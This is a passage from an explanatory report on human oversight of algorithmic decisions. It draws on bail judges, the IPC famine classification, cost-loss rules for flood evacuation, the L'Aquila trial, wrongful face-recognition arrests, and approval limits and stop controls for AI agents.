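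When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than it would have done alone. Nearly 70% could have done better by tossing a coin. On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%.

The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm. They had about as many years of experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release. A river officer who has just missed a flood may well react similarly and start confirming every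 flag.

*Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, cautions that the evidence for judges who outperform an algorithm comes from a sample of only 62. Still, those judges faced a different task from the call workers in Allegheny County, who were correcting a model that had the wrong facts and could look up the right ones. The judges were trying to predict better than a model that was working properly, and they generally decided from a written report before a hearing of less than five minutes. Local experts may be better at noticing that a model's inputs are wrong than at improving on its predictions when the inputs are right.

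Local experts also disagree with one another. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) built models that imitated individual judges and found that a model of one judge was much worse at predicting the decisions of other judges. A defendant's outcome may therefore depend on which judge hears the case.

Discretion can increase or reduce unfairness. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers, cites research in which Kentucky judges overrode low-risk scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones. It also cites research in which child-welfare call workers narrowed racial gaps by adjusting how they responded to scores. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after Allegheny introduced its tool.

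Experts sometimes override a score for reasons unrelated to prediction. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes research finding that judges in Virginia were lenient with young defendants despite their high risk scores. The judges may have thought that young people deserved less blame, and testing the score's accuracy could not settle that question. The paper also cites fieldwork in a police department and a criminal court, where algorithmic tools tended to move discretion to less visible parts of the organisation. An institution that wants to know whether its experts are correcting factual errors or applying different values has to ask them to record their reasons.

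### A shared standard for food crises

Analysts of food crises have spent two decades working out how to settle such disagreements. Several agencies used to assess the same country separately and reach different conclusions, which slowed aid. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC) began in Somalia in 2004 to give them a common scale. It now guides about $6 billion of aid a year, according to *Inside the black box*, a study of its consistency. People rather than AI models make the classifications, but an institution that uses AI could borrow the IPC's rules for evidence and dissent.

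The IPC scale has five phases, from minimal food insecurity to famine. Under the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), a working group in each country brings together analysts from the government, UN agencies and charities. For each analysis, the group fills in a grid of organisations and fields, such as nutrition, markets and conflict, to identify missing expertise. The team should include people who know local conditions, and most members should have passed a test on the method.

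The analysts score each piece of evidence on how sound its method is and how recent it is. Evidence that is less than "somewhat reliable" can help explain a finding but can't count towards the classification. The team then compares the evidence with the same table of thresholds used for every country, and gives an area the most severe phase for which at least 20% of its people are in that phase or a worse one.

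A famine classification requires reliable evidence that three measures have passed, or will pass, these thresholds:

- more than 20% of households have extreme food gaps
- more than 30% of children are acutely malnourished
- more than 2 people in every 10,000 die each day

If the evidence is weaker but still meets a minimum standard, the group can classify the area as "Famine Likely", which should prompt immediate action and a search for better data.

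The team tries to reach consensus, which does not have to be unanimous, with the help of a trained facilitator. If an organisation still disagrees, the team may document the organisation's view and pass it on to decision-makers. If the dispute is about Phase 4 (emergency), the dissenters can request an external review. An organisation can also publish its own "IPC-compatible" classification, with a disclaimer that it is not based on consensus among partners.

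Any famine classification has to go through a further review. According to an IPC (2025) fact sheet, a review can start when the country group finds a famine, when its members cannot agree on whether there is one, when the IPC's global support unit is concerned, or when a global partner requests it. A committee of international experts in fields such as nutrition and health then examines the data and analysis, according to UN News' *What is famine?*

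The IPC Famine Review Committee's *IPC Yemen Famine Review* (2022) shows what outsiders can contribute. The committee found the country group's classifications broadly plausible in three areas. In two others, Midi and Haradh, it concluded that the evidence did not support a famine classification, because the group had extrapolated from data collected in another area, Abs. The committee could see that the local analysts had too little information about Midi without knowing more about the area than they did.

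The IPC separates the classification of need from decisions about aid, in which agencies also consider money, logistics and security. This helps keep analysts from adjusting the level of need they report to match the available funds. Likewise, in the flood region, an officer's estimate of whether the school will flood should not depend on whether buses are available to evacuate it.

The separation is incomplete, because a forecast of hunger has to account for likely aid. IPC projections include assistance that agencies have planned and can probably fund and deliver. If the funding doesn't arrive, the projection may be too optimistic and need updating.

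A severe classification does not guarantee a response unless a donor has agreed in advance to release money at a given phase. allAfrica's *El Niño Adds New Hunger Hotspots* (2026) says that two UN agencies reported a risk of famine in 13 areas of Sudan in November 2026. Food and nutrition funding for the five worst hotspots, including Sudan, fell by 62% between 2022 and 2025.

The Famine Review Committee sometimes goes beyond classification. Lebanon24's *السودان أمام أسوأ السيناريوهات.. المجاعة تهدد دارفور وكردفان*, a news report in Arabic, describes the committee's call for much more aid to Sudan and for diplomatic pressure on the warring parties. The appeal is understandable, but it makes the committee's findings easier for a government to dismiss as advocacy.

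### Disputes over the food standard

One dispute is about consistency. *Inside the black box* analysed 1,849 IPC assessments from 15 countries between 2019 and 2023. The vast majority followed the official guidance, but the guidance allowed a wide range of results from the same evidence. Groups in different places gave different weight to the same measures of hunger, and there was some evidence that the weights also changed over time within the same place.

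Local conditions can justify some of this variation. Questions about selling livestock, for example, are of little use where few households keep animals. But an outsider can't easily tell a sensible local adjustment from an arbitrary one unless the group explains its reasoning. The reliability scores rarely help, because several measures usually come from one survey and so get the same score.

A phase can also hide large differences between areas. In an example from the same study, one area has 20% of its people in Phase 4 or 5 and another has 85%, yet both are classified as Phase 4. A donor who looked only at the phase would treat them alike.

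Analysts also disagree about how strict the evidence rules should be. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives* reports concern that waiting for data delays help. Luca Russo, who chaired the IPC's steering committee, replied that after a false declaration "people will not listen next time". Vanessa Roy of the Famine Early Warning Systems Network, an IPC partner, pointed out that the word "famine" draws resources away from other places. She blamed the international community's fixation on the thresholds more than the thresholds themselves. The IPC tries to prompt earlier action by saying that Phase 4 already requires urgent help to save lives.

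The errors may more often be undercounts. *Inside the black box* cites a related analysis by Lentz and colleagues, who estimate that IPC assessments miss as many as one in four hungry people in the areas they cover. Missing data make this worse. In 2025 the IPC identified famine in Gaza Governorate and parts of Sudan (Zawya, *Acute food insecurity and malnutrition remain alarmingly high as crises deepen*, 2026), yet that year's worldwide count of hungry people looked stable largely because analysts had assessed fewer countries (Down To Earth, *More than 266 million people face acute food insecurity, conflict main driver*, 2026).

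AI forecasts might fill some of these gaps. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence for Early Warning Systems* (Tiggeloven, Pfeiffer and colleagues, 2025) reviewed AI methods for warning of natural hazards and found gaps in knowledge, application and policy, but it did not test AI forecasts within the IPC. An IPC projection is currently a group's judgement of the most likely future, with its assumptions written down. The group could treat an AI forecast as one more piece of evidence and score its reliability, but a forecast based on the same household survey as the group's other evidence would add little independent information.

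### Ways to settle a disagreement

Consensus suits the IPC because an analysis usually takes one to three months, including a workshop of about a week. A flood flag covers only the current day, so the modellers and officers need a faster way to settle disagreements about it. They could still use consensus before the season to agree on what counts as a flood and which local facts justify rejecting a flag.

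The region could let officers veto flags, so that the director ignores any they reject. Requiring consensus between the model and the officer has the same effect, although it sounds more cautious. Alternatively, a third expert could decide the disputed cases. The table shows average results for a season like the last one, assuming the third expert is as good as the officers and makes errors independently of theirs.

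| Rule | Flags acted on | Floods among them | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act on every flag | 67 | 18 | 49 |
| Officers can veto a flag | 32 | 17 | 15 |
| A third expert decides the flags that officers reject | 43 | 18 | 25 |

The veto removes 34 false alarms, but it also means that about one more flood a season is missed. The third expert catches most of those floods but brings back about 10 false alarms. If this expert relies only on the officer's report, their errors won't be independent of the officer's, and the benefit will be smaller.

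Escalation passes the dispute to someone with more authority or knowledge. In Allegheny County, workers needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a very high score, but not to investigate a low one. This makes sense if missing a child in danger is worse than an unnecessary visit. Workers still used their judgement, declining to investigate about a third of the cases with the mandatory label. A flood region could likewise let officers raise an alarm freely but require them to call a duty hydrologist before rejecting a flag.

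Recording a dissent gives the director the reason for the disagreement, though it doesn't settle anything on the day. "The officer disagrees" is much less useful than "the officer says the river is low, but the rain upstream has not arrived yet". The records also let the region check later who was right. Assessing any one officer this way could take years. If ten officers shared last season's 67 flags, each would have handled about seven, which is far too few to tell which officers resemble the best 10% of the bail judges.

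The flood region could combine these methods by agreeing on definitions before the season, escalating rejected flags on the day, and recording every disagreement. It would also need to decide what to do if nobody answers the phone.

### Oversight by teams

These methods depend on people being willing to disagree aloud. The IPC warns that consensus is difficult to reach where hierarchies are rigid. Similarly, junior doctors in hospitals may hold back opinions, and even facts, from a senior colleague.

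*'Team-in-the-loop'* (Morgan, Hashem and colleagues, 2023) analyses this using the work of the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied the rules people follow in practice, written or unwritten. It applies her seven types of rule to clinical oversight in England and Wales. The flood questions in the table extend that analysis.

| Type of rule | In a hospital team | In the flood region |
|---|---|---|
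| Position: what roles exist | Trainees, consultants and other specialists | Who speaks for each district? |
| Boundary: who can enter or leave a role | Regulators license doctors and set training requirements | Can a resident report as well as an officer? |
| Aggregation: how contributions become a decision | Several professions contribute, and a named consultant is responsible | Does an officer's rejection cancel a flag? |
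| Information: who knows what | Seniors question juniors about their reasoning | Do officers see the score, and do modellers hear about the culvert? |
| Payoff: rewards and sanctions | Failures of oversight can bring sanctions | Do officers get credit for stopping a false alarm? |
| Scope: which outcomes are possible | National guidance limits the treatment options | Can the director close a school without evacuating the district? |
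| Choice: what a person can do in a given situation | Trusted juniors have more freedom to act | Can an officer warn the school directly? |

Putting one person in charge of checking an AI tool may not be enough. A consultant can ask a junior doctor why they suspect an infection and use the answer to judge how far to trust them, but may not be able to question an AI tool in the same way. Senior doctors also have professional reasons to train juniors, but may have less incentive to spend time finding out why a tool keeps making mistakes.

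Technical experts may also lack standing. Morgan and colleagues cite a 2022 health service report which found that low pay grades made digital staff hard to keep and that few held senior positions. A data scientist may therefore know that a tool is failing but have no one senior to tell. Their analysis draws mainly on existing literature and does not test whether changing any of these rules reduces errors.

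In *Humans-around-the-loop*, Banks (2026) argues that good oversight depends on the relationships that professionals who use AI have with each other, with developers, and with the people their decisions affect. She worries that a confident-looking output will discourage professionals from asking colleagues for advice. This is an argument rather than a finding, but it matches the flood example. An officer who used to phone the next district upstream may stop once the model provides a score. The director would then lose a source of independent information without anyone having decided to give it up.

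### Who counts as a local expert

Job titles and years of service are poor guides to who has useful local knowledge. The best and worst bail judges, for example, had similar experience. A better test is whether a person has relevant information that the model lacks, and whether someone can check it. By that test, a resident who can see a culvert may be a better source on its current condition than an officer 20 kilometres away.

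Even close observation has limits. *Inside the black box* describes researchers who interviewed and observed households at length and still found it extremely difficult to tell emergency conditions from famine. Local people can also have interests that affect what they report. A shopkeeper may play down a flood that would close the street, and a government that hosts an IPC working group may not want to find a famine. Including several organisations and an outside reviewer reduces this risk.

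Affected people have a limited part in the IPC. Their answers to survey questions about what they have eaten and how they are coping count as evidence. But the grid for choosing analysts has no column for them, although it has one for national charities, civil society and the private sector. The IPC also acknowledges that data on refugees, displaced people and marginalised groups are usually limited, so the surveys may miss some of the people most at risk.

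Families in the child-welfare system may know about errors in their records that no call worker would spot. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research finding that affected communities' comfort with risk-scoring tools depended partly on how agencies communicated risk information to caseworkers and families. A family that never learns about a score can't point out that the score is based on someone else's criminal record.

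Affected people also have a claim to be heard that doesn't depend on how accurate they are. Modellers and officers can estimate that using a third expert would catch almost one more flood a season than an officer's veto, but would also raise about 10 more false alarms. Residents would have to leave home unnecessarily in a false alarm or be caught in a missed flood, so the director should ask them before the season starts which method they prefer.

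## Authority to act on an output

Suppose an officer has confirmed this morning's flag, so the chance of a flood in the district is about 54%. The director still has to decide what to do, and the same forecast may justify one action but not another. A 54% chance is enough reason to move cars out of a riverside car park, because moving them takes little effort. But moving intensive-care patients out of a riverside hospital could kill some of them, so the director may want to be much surer of a flood first.

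SAPEA's *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency and Crisis Management* (2025), an evidence review for the European Commission, rates AI as effective in early-warning systems for frequent disasters such as floods. It finds AI not yet well suited to situations that involve moral choices or trade-offs, and an evacuation involves both.

### The cost-loss rule

Weather forecasters have a simple rule for turning a probability into a decision. Let *C* be the cost of acting, *L* the loss that acting would avoid if the flood came, and *p* the chance of a flood. A director who evacuates pays *C* whether or not the river rises. A director who stays put loses *L* if the flood comes and nothing if it doesn't, which averages *p* × *L* over many similar days. Evacuating is cheaper on average when *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. Dividing both sides by *L* gives the rule:

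act when *p* > *C* / *L*.

*L* includes only the loss that an evacuation can prevent. Water will ruin the school's floors whether or not children are in the building, so that damage doesn't count. The rule also assumes that acting prevents all of the loss in *L*.

If an evacuation costs 1 unit and the avoidable loss is 4, the threshold for evacuating is 1/4, or 25%. A flag is right about 27% of the time, which is just above the threshold. Once an officer has rejected a flag, the chance that it is right is about 3%, which is below the threshold.

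| Policy over last season | Evacuations | Floods without an evacuation | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never evacuate | 0 | 20 | 80 |
| Evacuate on every flag | 67 | 2 | 75 |
| Evacuate only on flags with scores near 0.8 | 20 | 12 | 68 |
| Evacuate only on flags that officers confirm | About 32 | About 3 | About 43 |
| Evacuate for every flood and nothing else | 20 | 0 | 20 |

CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the same calculation as a formula. The formula multiplies the hits and false alarms by *C* and the misses by *L*, adds the results, and divides by the number of forecasts to get an average.

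Even a perfect forecast would leave costs of 20, so no forecast could save more than 60. Acting on every flag saves 5, and acting only on confirmed flags saves about 37. The table leaves out the cost of the officers' checks, but each check would have to cost nearly half as much as an evacuation before the region did just as well without the checks.

The small saving from acting on every flag may not be real. Based on one season's record, the share of flags that are right could be anywhere from about 18% to 39%, a range that includes the 25% threshold. The director can't tell from this whether evacuating on every flag is better than never evacuating.

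The rule also helps the residents choose between an officers' veto and a third expert. The season would cost about 51 with the third expert, compared with 43 under the veto. The third expert costs less only if the avoidable loss is more than about 13 times the cost of an evacuation. The loss may well be that large where a flood could trap a school full of children.

### Where the simple rule needs adjusting

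An evacuation that starts late may avert only half of the avoidable loss. Its cost is then half of the loss it averts instead of a quarter, so the director needs a 50% chance of a flood, rather than 25%, to justify it. A flag that justified an evacuation at 8 a.m. may not justify one at noon unless a flood has become more likely.

Waiting can still be better if the next forecast will be much more accurate. *Decide Now or Wait for the Next Forecast?* (2020) extends the cost-loss rule to this problem. Suppose the gauges will show for certain by noon whether the district will flood, and evacuating then would still work but cost more. Evacuating now means paying on every flagged day, while waiting means paying the higher noon price only on the 27% of flagged days that flood. Waiting is therefore cheaper on average unless evacuating at noon costs more than about 3.7 times as much as evacuating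 now.

False alarms may also make people less willing to leave home next time. Roulston and Smith (2004) built this into the rule by letting the share of people who comply depend on how often warnings are false, and found that the best threshold for issuing a warning can be higher than *C* / *L*. If a region evacuated on every 27% flag, its orders could be saving much less than 4 after a few seasons.

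The rule minimises the average cost over many decisions, but one terrible season may bankrupt a small town before its losses average out. Stephenson therefore derives formulas for both the expected total loss and how much it varies.

Deciding which losses to count is harder. Suppose the director is deciding where to put up temporary flood barriers, which cost 1 each, and measures losses by property value. In a street of expensive houses, a barrier would save 8 in a flood, so it is worth putting up if the chance of flooding is above 12.5%. In a street of cheap houses, it would save 2, so the threshold is 50%. If both streets are flagged with a 27% chance of flooding, the director would protect only the expensive one. Residents of the other street could reasonably object, even though the arithmetic is correct. The director could count households instead of money, but a forecast can't show which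 measure is right.

Some decisions can't be made by this kind of trade-off. A police chief who applied the cost-loss rule could justify arresting somebody on a 5% suspicion if the crime were serious enough. The law doesn't allow this, because a person has a right not to be locked up without good evidence, however useful the arrest might be to everyone else.

### Setting the threshold

The modellers chose the score at which the model flags a district. If the director evacuates every flagged district, the modellers have set the region's evacuation policy.

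Suppose the modellers respond to complaints about false alarms by raising the threshold, so that only scores near 0.8 produce a flag. Last season, this would have cut the number of flags from 67 to 20 and raised the share that were right from 27% to 40%. The modellers could honestly report this as an improvement, but the number of floods without a flag would have risen from 2 to 12.

The change lowers the season's cost from 75 to 68 if the avoidable loss is 4, but raises it from 87 to 140 if the avoidable loss is 10. In both cases the director signs every evacuation order, but the modellers have decided which districts the director will never be asked to evacuate.

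Leaving a threshold at the software's default is also a choice, but few people who do so have checked that the default suits their decision. On a well-calibrated score, a default of 0.5 is right only if the loss that acting would prevent is exactly twice the loss that acting causes.

Di Bucci, Dolce and Savadori (2019), in *Deciding (or not) on the acceptable level of seismic risk*, say that scientists should supply a range of values with their probabilities and the decision-maker should pick the threshold. They accept that any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but want the decision-maker to choose it openly and set out the costs, benefits and social values behind it. They also observe that politicians often fail to make this choice. The modellers then have to choose a threshold themselves, because the software won't run without one.

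Modellers can at least make the choice of threshold visible by giving the director a table, before the season, of the missed floods and false alarms expected at each possible threshold. The director would then sign for one threshold, and the modellers would not change it without a new signature.

### Pre-agreed triggers and discretion

A director who has fixed a threshold can also decide in advance what will happen when a forecast passes it. Humanitarian agencies call this anticipatory action. Before the season, they agree on a trigger (a forecast threshold), a list of actions and the money to pay for them. In Anticipation Hub's *An approach that works*, an "activation" means that the forecast has reached the trigger, the money has gone out and the agencies have carried out the actions. The 121 activations in 2024 reached over 17 million people with $110.7 million of funding, according to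 figures that CARE (2026) cites.

One argument for triggers is that many warnings have not led to action in time. *The Long Road to Acting Ahead* attributes this to poor communication, weak local capacity, and a lack of money and political will. An official with full discretion also has good reasons to wait, since tomorrow's forecast will be better and newspapers will report a needless evacuation. A trigger removes the need to find money and get approvals while the water is rising, which is why OCHA, the UN's humanitarian coordination office, wants thresholds or decision rules agreed beforehand. Residents can then debate the threshold without time pressure. PreventionWeb notes that donors and agencies have to accept some uncertainty to act early.

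The case for discretion is that a trigger responds only to the information its designers built into it. For example, a trigger based on the flood model's score will not respond to a blocked culvert. The director may know about the culvert, and may also know that the evacuation route is already under water or that the upstream gauge broke last night. Designers also often have to set the trigger from limited records. The IFRC, the international Red Cross federation, found that analysing past impacts and setting thresholds were the hardest parts of writing its simplified protocols for early action.

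The same review shows how some of those triggers performed. By June 2025, national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies had activated five of the simplified protocols, for a cold wave in Kazakhstan, a heatwave in Greece, and floods in Nigeria, Nepal and Djibouti. The hazard did not arrive in Nepal or Djibouti, but it did in Kazakhstan, Nigeria and Greece. In two of those three countries, the activation came much closer to the event than planned, and the societies missed chances to protect people. The five activations reached at least 176,736 people, but 108,217 of them received only early warnings through social media.

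Two false alarms in five cases is a reasonable record under the cost-loss rule. If the 60% success rate continued, acting would be worthwhile whenever the avoidable loss was more than about 1.7 times the cost of acting. But five cases are too few to establish a rate. The late activations are more worrying than the false alarms, because speed is the main reason to have a trigger.

Nigeria's floods of September 2025 set off a larger, government-backed plan. OCHA (2026) quotes a Nigerian official who saw families keep their homes and farmers keep their seeds. OCHA helped to run the plan, so this is not independent evidence. A more critical review published by Anticipation Hub (2025) called for better triggers and thresholds, shared lists of beneficiaries, and steps to include people missing from the official registers, who would otherwise get no help even if the trigger were perfectly timed.

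Anticipation Hub's *Beyond 'Does it work?'* concludes that anticipatory action works, but that its results vary with the severity of the shock, the size of the cash payment and whether households can do anything useful with early help. Few of the underlying studies were designed to test these explanations.

Evidence that early help works better than late help also doesn't quite show that a trigger works better than a person. A fair test would compare a trigger with an official who has the same money ready and is free to decide when to spend it. Until someone runs that test, the flood region could sensibly use triggers for steps that are cheap and easy to undo, such as sending buses to the school, and leave the evacuation order to the director. The director could order an evacuation without a trigger, but would have to write down a reason for holding the buses back.

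### The L'Aquila earthquake

In 2009, Italian officials used a meeting of scientists to reassure the public about earthquakes, and a week later an earthquake killed many of those people. *Reflections on the L'Aquila trial and the social dimensions of disaster risk* (Imperiale and Vanclay, 2019) reconstructs what happened from over 1,100 pages of trial documents.

Small tremors had been shaking L'Aquila, a city in central Italy, since October 2008. On 30 March 2009 the regional civil protection office announced that it foresaw no more shocks, and one of about magnitude 4 struck that afternoon. Guido Bertolaso, who headed the national Civil Protection Department, phoned the regional councillor responsible to complain about the announcement, since nobody can make such a promise. In the same call he said he was sending leading earthquake experts to L'Aquila as "a media move", to calm people.

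The experts met for one hour on the evening of 31 March. They agreed that nobody could predict earthquakes and that stronger tremors were unlikely. Franco Barberi, the chair, said that a big earthquake would come sooner or later and that the only defence was stronger buildings and better planning. Nobody asked the regional civil protection official in the room about emergency plans. The councillor closed the meeting by thanking the experts for statements that would let her reassure the public.

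But the reassurance most people heard came from an interview recorded before the meeting. Bernardo De Bernardinis, Bertolaso's deputy, told a local television station that there was no danger, that the tremors were helpfully releasing energy, and that people would do better to have a glass of wine than to worry. According to *Lessons Learned from L'Aquila Trial for Scientists' Communication*, at least two television stations and a newspaper then reported his words as if the scientists had announced them.

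At 3:32 a.m. on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed 309 people. Relatives of some victims said they would normally have left the house after a tremor but had stayed indoors because of what officials had said.

Prosecutors charged De Bernardinis and six experts with manslaughter. As Eos points out, they accused the seven of assessing the risk poorly and falsely reassuring people, not of failing to predict the earthquake. In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted all seven and sentenced each to six years in prison.

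In November 2014 an appeal court acquitted the six experts. It upheld De Bernardinis's conviction on 13 counts of manslaughter, cleared him of 16 others, and cut his sentence to two years, suspended. According to Cartlidge's *Why Italian earthquake scientists were exonerated* (2015), the judges accepted that official reassurance had led some victims to stay indoors, but held De Bernardinis alone responsible for that reassurance. They said the experts had to answer only for whether they followed the science of the time. On 20 November 2015 Italy's highest court upheld the six acquittals (INGV, *Verdict of the Supreme Court*) and De Bernardinis's conviction (Physics Today, *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case*, 2015).

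People still disagree about the experts' role. Imperiale and Vanclay call the meeting a political stunt, and cite evidence that two participants phoned Bertolaso that night to say it had gone "as instructed". The appeal judges also said there was no reason to think the tremors had raised the risk of a large earthquake. The seismologist Francesco Mulargia told Cartlidge that this was scientifically false. He said that 99 in 100 swarms of tremors are not followed by a large earthquake, but that a swarm is still an important warning sign.

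Under the cost-loss rule, even a chance of one in a hundred justifies any precaution that costs less than a hundredth of the loss it would avoid. The chance on a particular night is lower than for a whole swarm, but going outside after a tremor takes very little effort, and people in cracked buildings stood to lose their lives. Di Bucci and colleagues, including Dolce, one of the six acquitted experts, attribute part of the trouble to nobody having decided what level of risk was acceptable.

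The experts could have reported that a strong earthquake was unlikely but possible. An official could then have taken responsibility, under their own name, for advising people in weak buildings what to do after a tremor. Instead, Bertolaso had chosen the message before the experts met, and the public mistook an official's opinion for a scientific finding.

### A face match treated as proof

In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his wife and two young daughters for a theft he had not committed, and held him for thirty hours. The American Civil Liberties Union, which represented him, describes in *Williams v. City of Detroit* how the mistake grew.

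In 2018, someone stole watches from a shop. Detroit officers took a blurry still from the shop's security video and sent it to the Michigan State Police, whose face-recognition search returned Robert Williams's expired driving licence as a possible match. The officers put his photo in a lineup and showed the lineup to a security contractor for the shop, who had not been there on the day of the theft and had only watched the same video. A detective then applied for an arrest warrant but left out information that would have shown the magistrate how weak the match and the lineup were.

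The lineup was hardly independent of the software's match, though it looked like a second piece of evidence. Face-recognition software picks people who look like the person in the image, so a witness who sees the match in a lineup is quite likely to choose it, whether or not it is the right person. The flood officer who checks a flag against the same faulty gauge makes a similar mistake.

A person with a high match score may still be innocent. Suppose police looking for a thief search a million photos with software that wrongly matches one person in 100,000. The search will return about ten innocent people, and the thief may not be in the database.

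Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) quotes a Detroit police statement that officers had only general policies to follow when they arrested Williams. The department later wrote a face-recognition policy with three separate sign-offs. Even with that policy in place, police made another wrongful arrest in 2023, holding Porcha Woodruff for 11 hours when she was eight months pregnant.

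Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000, according to ABC News' *Detroit paying $300,000 to man wrongly accused of theft*, and to adopt much more specific rules. ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement* (2024) lists them:

- Police may not hold a lineup on the strength of a match alone. They first need independent and reliable evidence that links the person to the crime.
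- A match plus a lineup is never enough for an arrest warrant. The detective must document other evidence and get two supervisors to sign.
- Investigators must record the quality of the image and how many other photos of the same person the search failed to match. If the database held five photos of Williams and the software picked only one, that would be a reason for doubt.
- Prosecutors must receive these records whenever they charge someone in a case that involved a search.
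- The department must audit its face-recognition warrants back to 2017.

A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years. A detective who has only a match and a lineup has nothing to write on the form, so the rules don't depend on officers remembering to be sceptical.

Detroit police ran 100 facial recognition searches in 2023, 28 in 2024 and nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police*. Fewer searches mean fewer false matches to misuse. The figures can't show whether detectives now handle each match better, or how many crimes might have been solved with the searches that were not run.

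Elsewhere, the arrests have continued. The ACLU has counted at least 15 in the United States since 2019, according to Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026). Those arrested include Jalil Richardson, whom software flagged as an "85 percent match" for a man selling a stolen car in Jacksonville, Florida. Richardson lived 400 miles away, and time cards showed he had been at work. He spent 86 days in jail and lost his job, his house and custody of two of his children. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but Reason could identify only one other investigative step, a photo lineup.

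Angela Lipps of Tennessee spent about six months in jail over bank thefts in North Dakota, a state she says she had never visited. Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* reports her claim that a detective relied on an uncorroborated facial recognition match. In *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (Gould, 2026), a solicitor describes a similar case in Britain. He also quotes police commissioners on a laboratory test which found that the national police database's facial recognition tool was, in some circumstances, more likely to wrongly match black and Asian people than white people.

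In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss Alain Vizcay Osorio's lawsuit against the detective who had him arrested for cheque fraud. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, at this stage, to grant the detective the immunity that often protects officials from such suits. The detective denies wrongdoing, and no court has yet decided the facts. A New Jersey legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

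Osorio's police department already had a policy that a match was only a lead and could not establish probable cause without further investigation, according to Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana*. The sworn complaint said that the detective had found Osorio's photo using "investigative tools" and did not mention face recognition. So a rule that calls a match "only a lead" is too weak if nobody has to show the next decision-maker what came after the lead. (EU law takes another approach and requires two people to check certain biometric identifications.)

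### The powers to intervene

A reviewer who spots an error needs the authority to act on it. FedScoop's *Just having a 'human in the loop' is not AI governance*, an opinion piece about US federal agencies, recommends naming officials who can override or suspend a system. Oversight usually requires several powers, which different people can hold.

| Power | In the flood region | Who could use it in time |
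|---|---|---|
| Disregard an output | Ignore a flag caused by a broken gauge | Director, after a call from the modellers |
| Override it with another decision | Evacuate the school although the model has raised no flag | Director, or a named deputy |
| Reverse an action | Recall the buses or let residents go home | Officer for the buses, director for the residents |
| Stop the system | Suspend the model when several gauges fail | Modeller on duty |
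| Escalate a doubtful case | Call the duty hydrologist before rejecting a flag | Officer |

Disregarding an output and replacing it are both overrides in the broad sense, but replacing it requires more authority. For example, an officer who can tell the director to ignore a flag may not have the power to close a school.

The time available determines which powers people can use. Suppose the model flags the district at 8 a.m., the water will reach the school at 2 p.m., and an evacuation takes three hours. The director has to decide by 11. If the officer needs an hour to inspect the river and the hydrologist needs half an hour to review the case, there are 90 minutes to spare. If the water will arrive at noon instead, the director has to decide by 9, and the inspection leaves no time for the hydrologist's review.

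The region therefore has to decide beforehand what happens if neither the director nor the deputy can be reached. It could let the district officer close the school if neither has replied by the deadline. The officer would need this authority in writing, because people rarely give disruptive orders when they aren't sure they are allowed to.

Escalation helps only if the person consulted knows more or asks better questions. In 2023 a casino's face-recognition system in Reno, Nevada, matched a customer, Jason Killinger, to a man the casino had banned. Killinger was carrying a driving licence in his own name, and the young officer who responded rightly phoned his sergeant about the conflict. The sergeant told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could establish his identity, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. The officer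 has since testified that the arrest should never have happened.

Institutions often reverse decisions too late to undo the harm. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Richardson, but that didn't give him back his house. An institution should therefore demand stronger evidence before taking an action it can't undo, and rely less on people's right to complain afterwards.

Stopping a system also has consequences. If modellers switch off a flood model during a storm, the region gets no warnings unless it has a fallback. A crude rule, such as sending officers to any district whose upstream gauge passes three metres, would be enough for one night. Without a fallback, the modeller on duty will hesitate to stop even a model that is clearly failing.

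### When software acts before anyone reviews

An AI agent can both recommend a decision and carry it out, by sending messages, moving money or operating equipment. Its mistakes can therefore take effect before anyone reviews them. The clerk with 500 outputs to review spends nearly a minute on each. An agent acting directly on the same outputs might finish all 500 in that time. If 25 were wrong, all 25 mistakes would have taken effect before the clerk had finished reviewing the first output.

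The clerk could then no longer disregard or override anything, and could only reverse what the agent had done, where possible, and stop it from doing more.

An institution can hold some actions for human review, and the reasoning behind the cost-loss rule helps it choose which. Suppose 5% of the agent's intended actions are wrong and a reviewer would catch 40% of those, as the clerk did. Review would then prevent a wrong action 2% of the time, so it is worth waiting for if a wrong action would do more than 50 times as much harm as the delay. Counting the correct actions that the reviewer would spoil would raise this threshold. Many irreversible actions will meet the test, but few that are easy to undo will.

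In the flood region, an agent could reasonably put buses on standby or request a new gauge reading without asking anyone. It should need a person's approval to send an evacuation order or open a sluice gate that would flood the fields downstream. Limiting the number of districts it can send buses to without approval, say to three, would also prevent one faulty gauge from causing it to send out every bus.

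The stop control has to cover actions already under way. Switching off the agent is little use if 4,000 text messages are queued and go out anyway. The region should test the control on a dry day with the person who will be on duty at night, because the director may be asleep when it is needed.

Someone also has to list the actions the agent may take without approval. If an engineer writes this list while installing the software, the engineer decides which mistakes the region will discover only after the agent has acted. The director should sign the list for the same reason the director should sign the flood threshold.

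## Assigning roles within and between institutions

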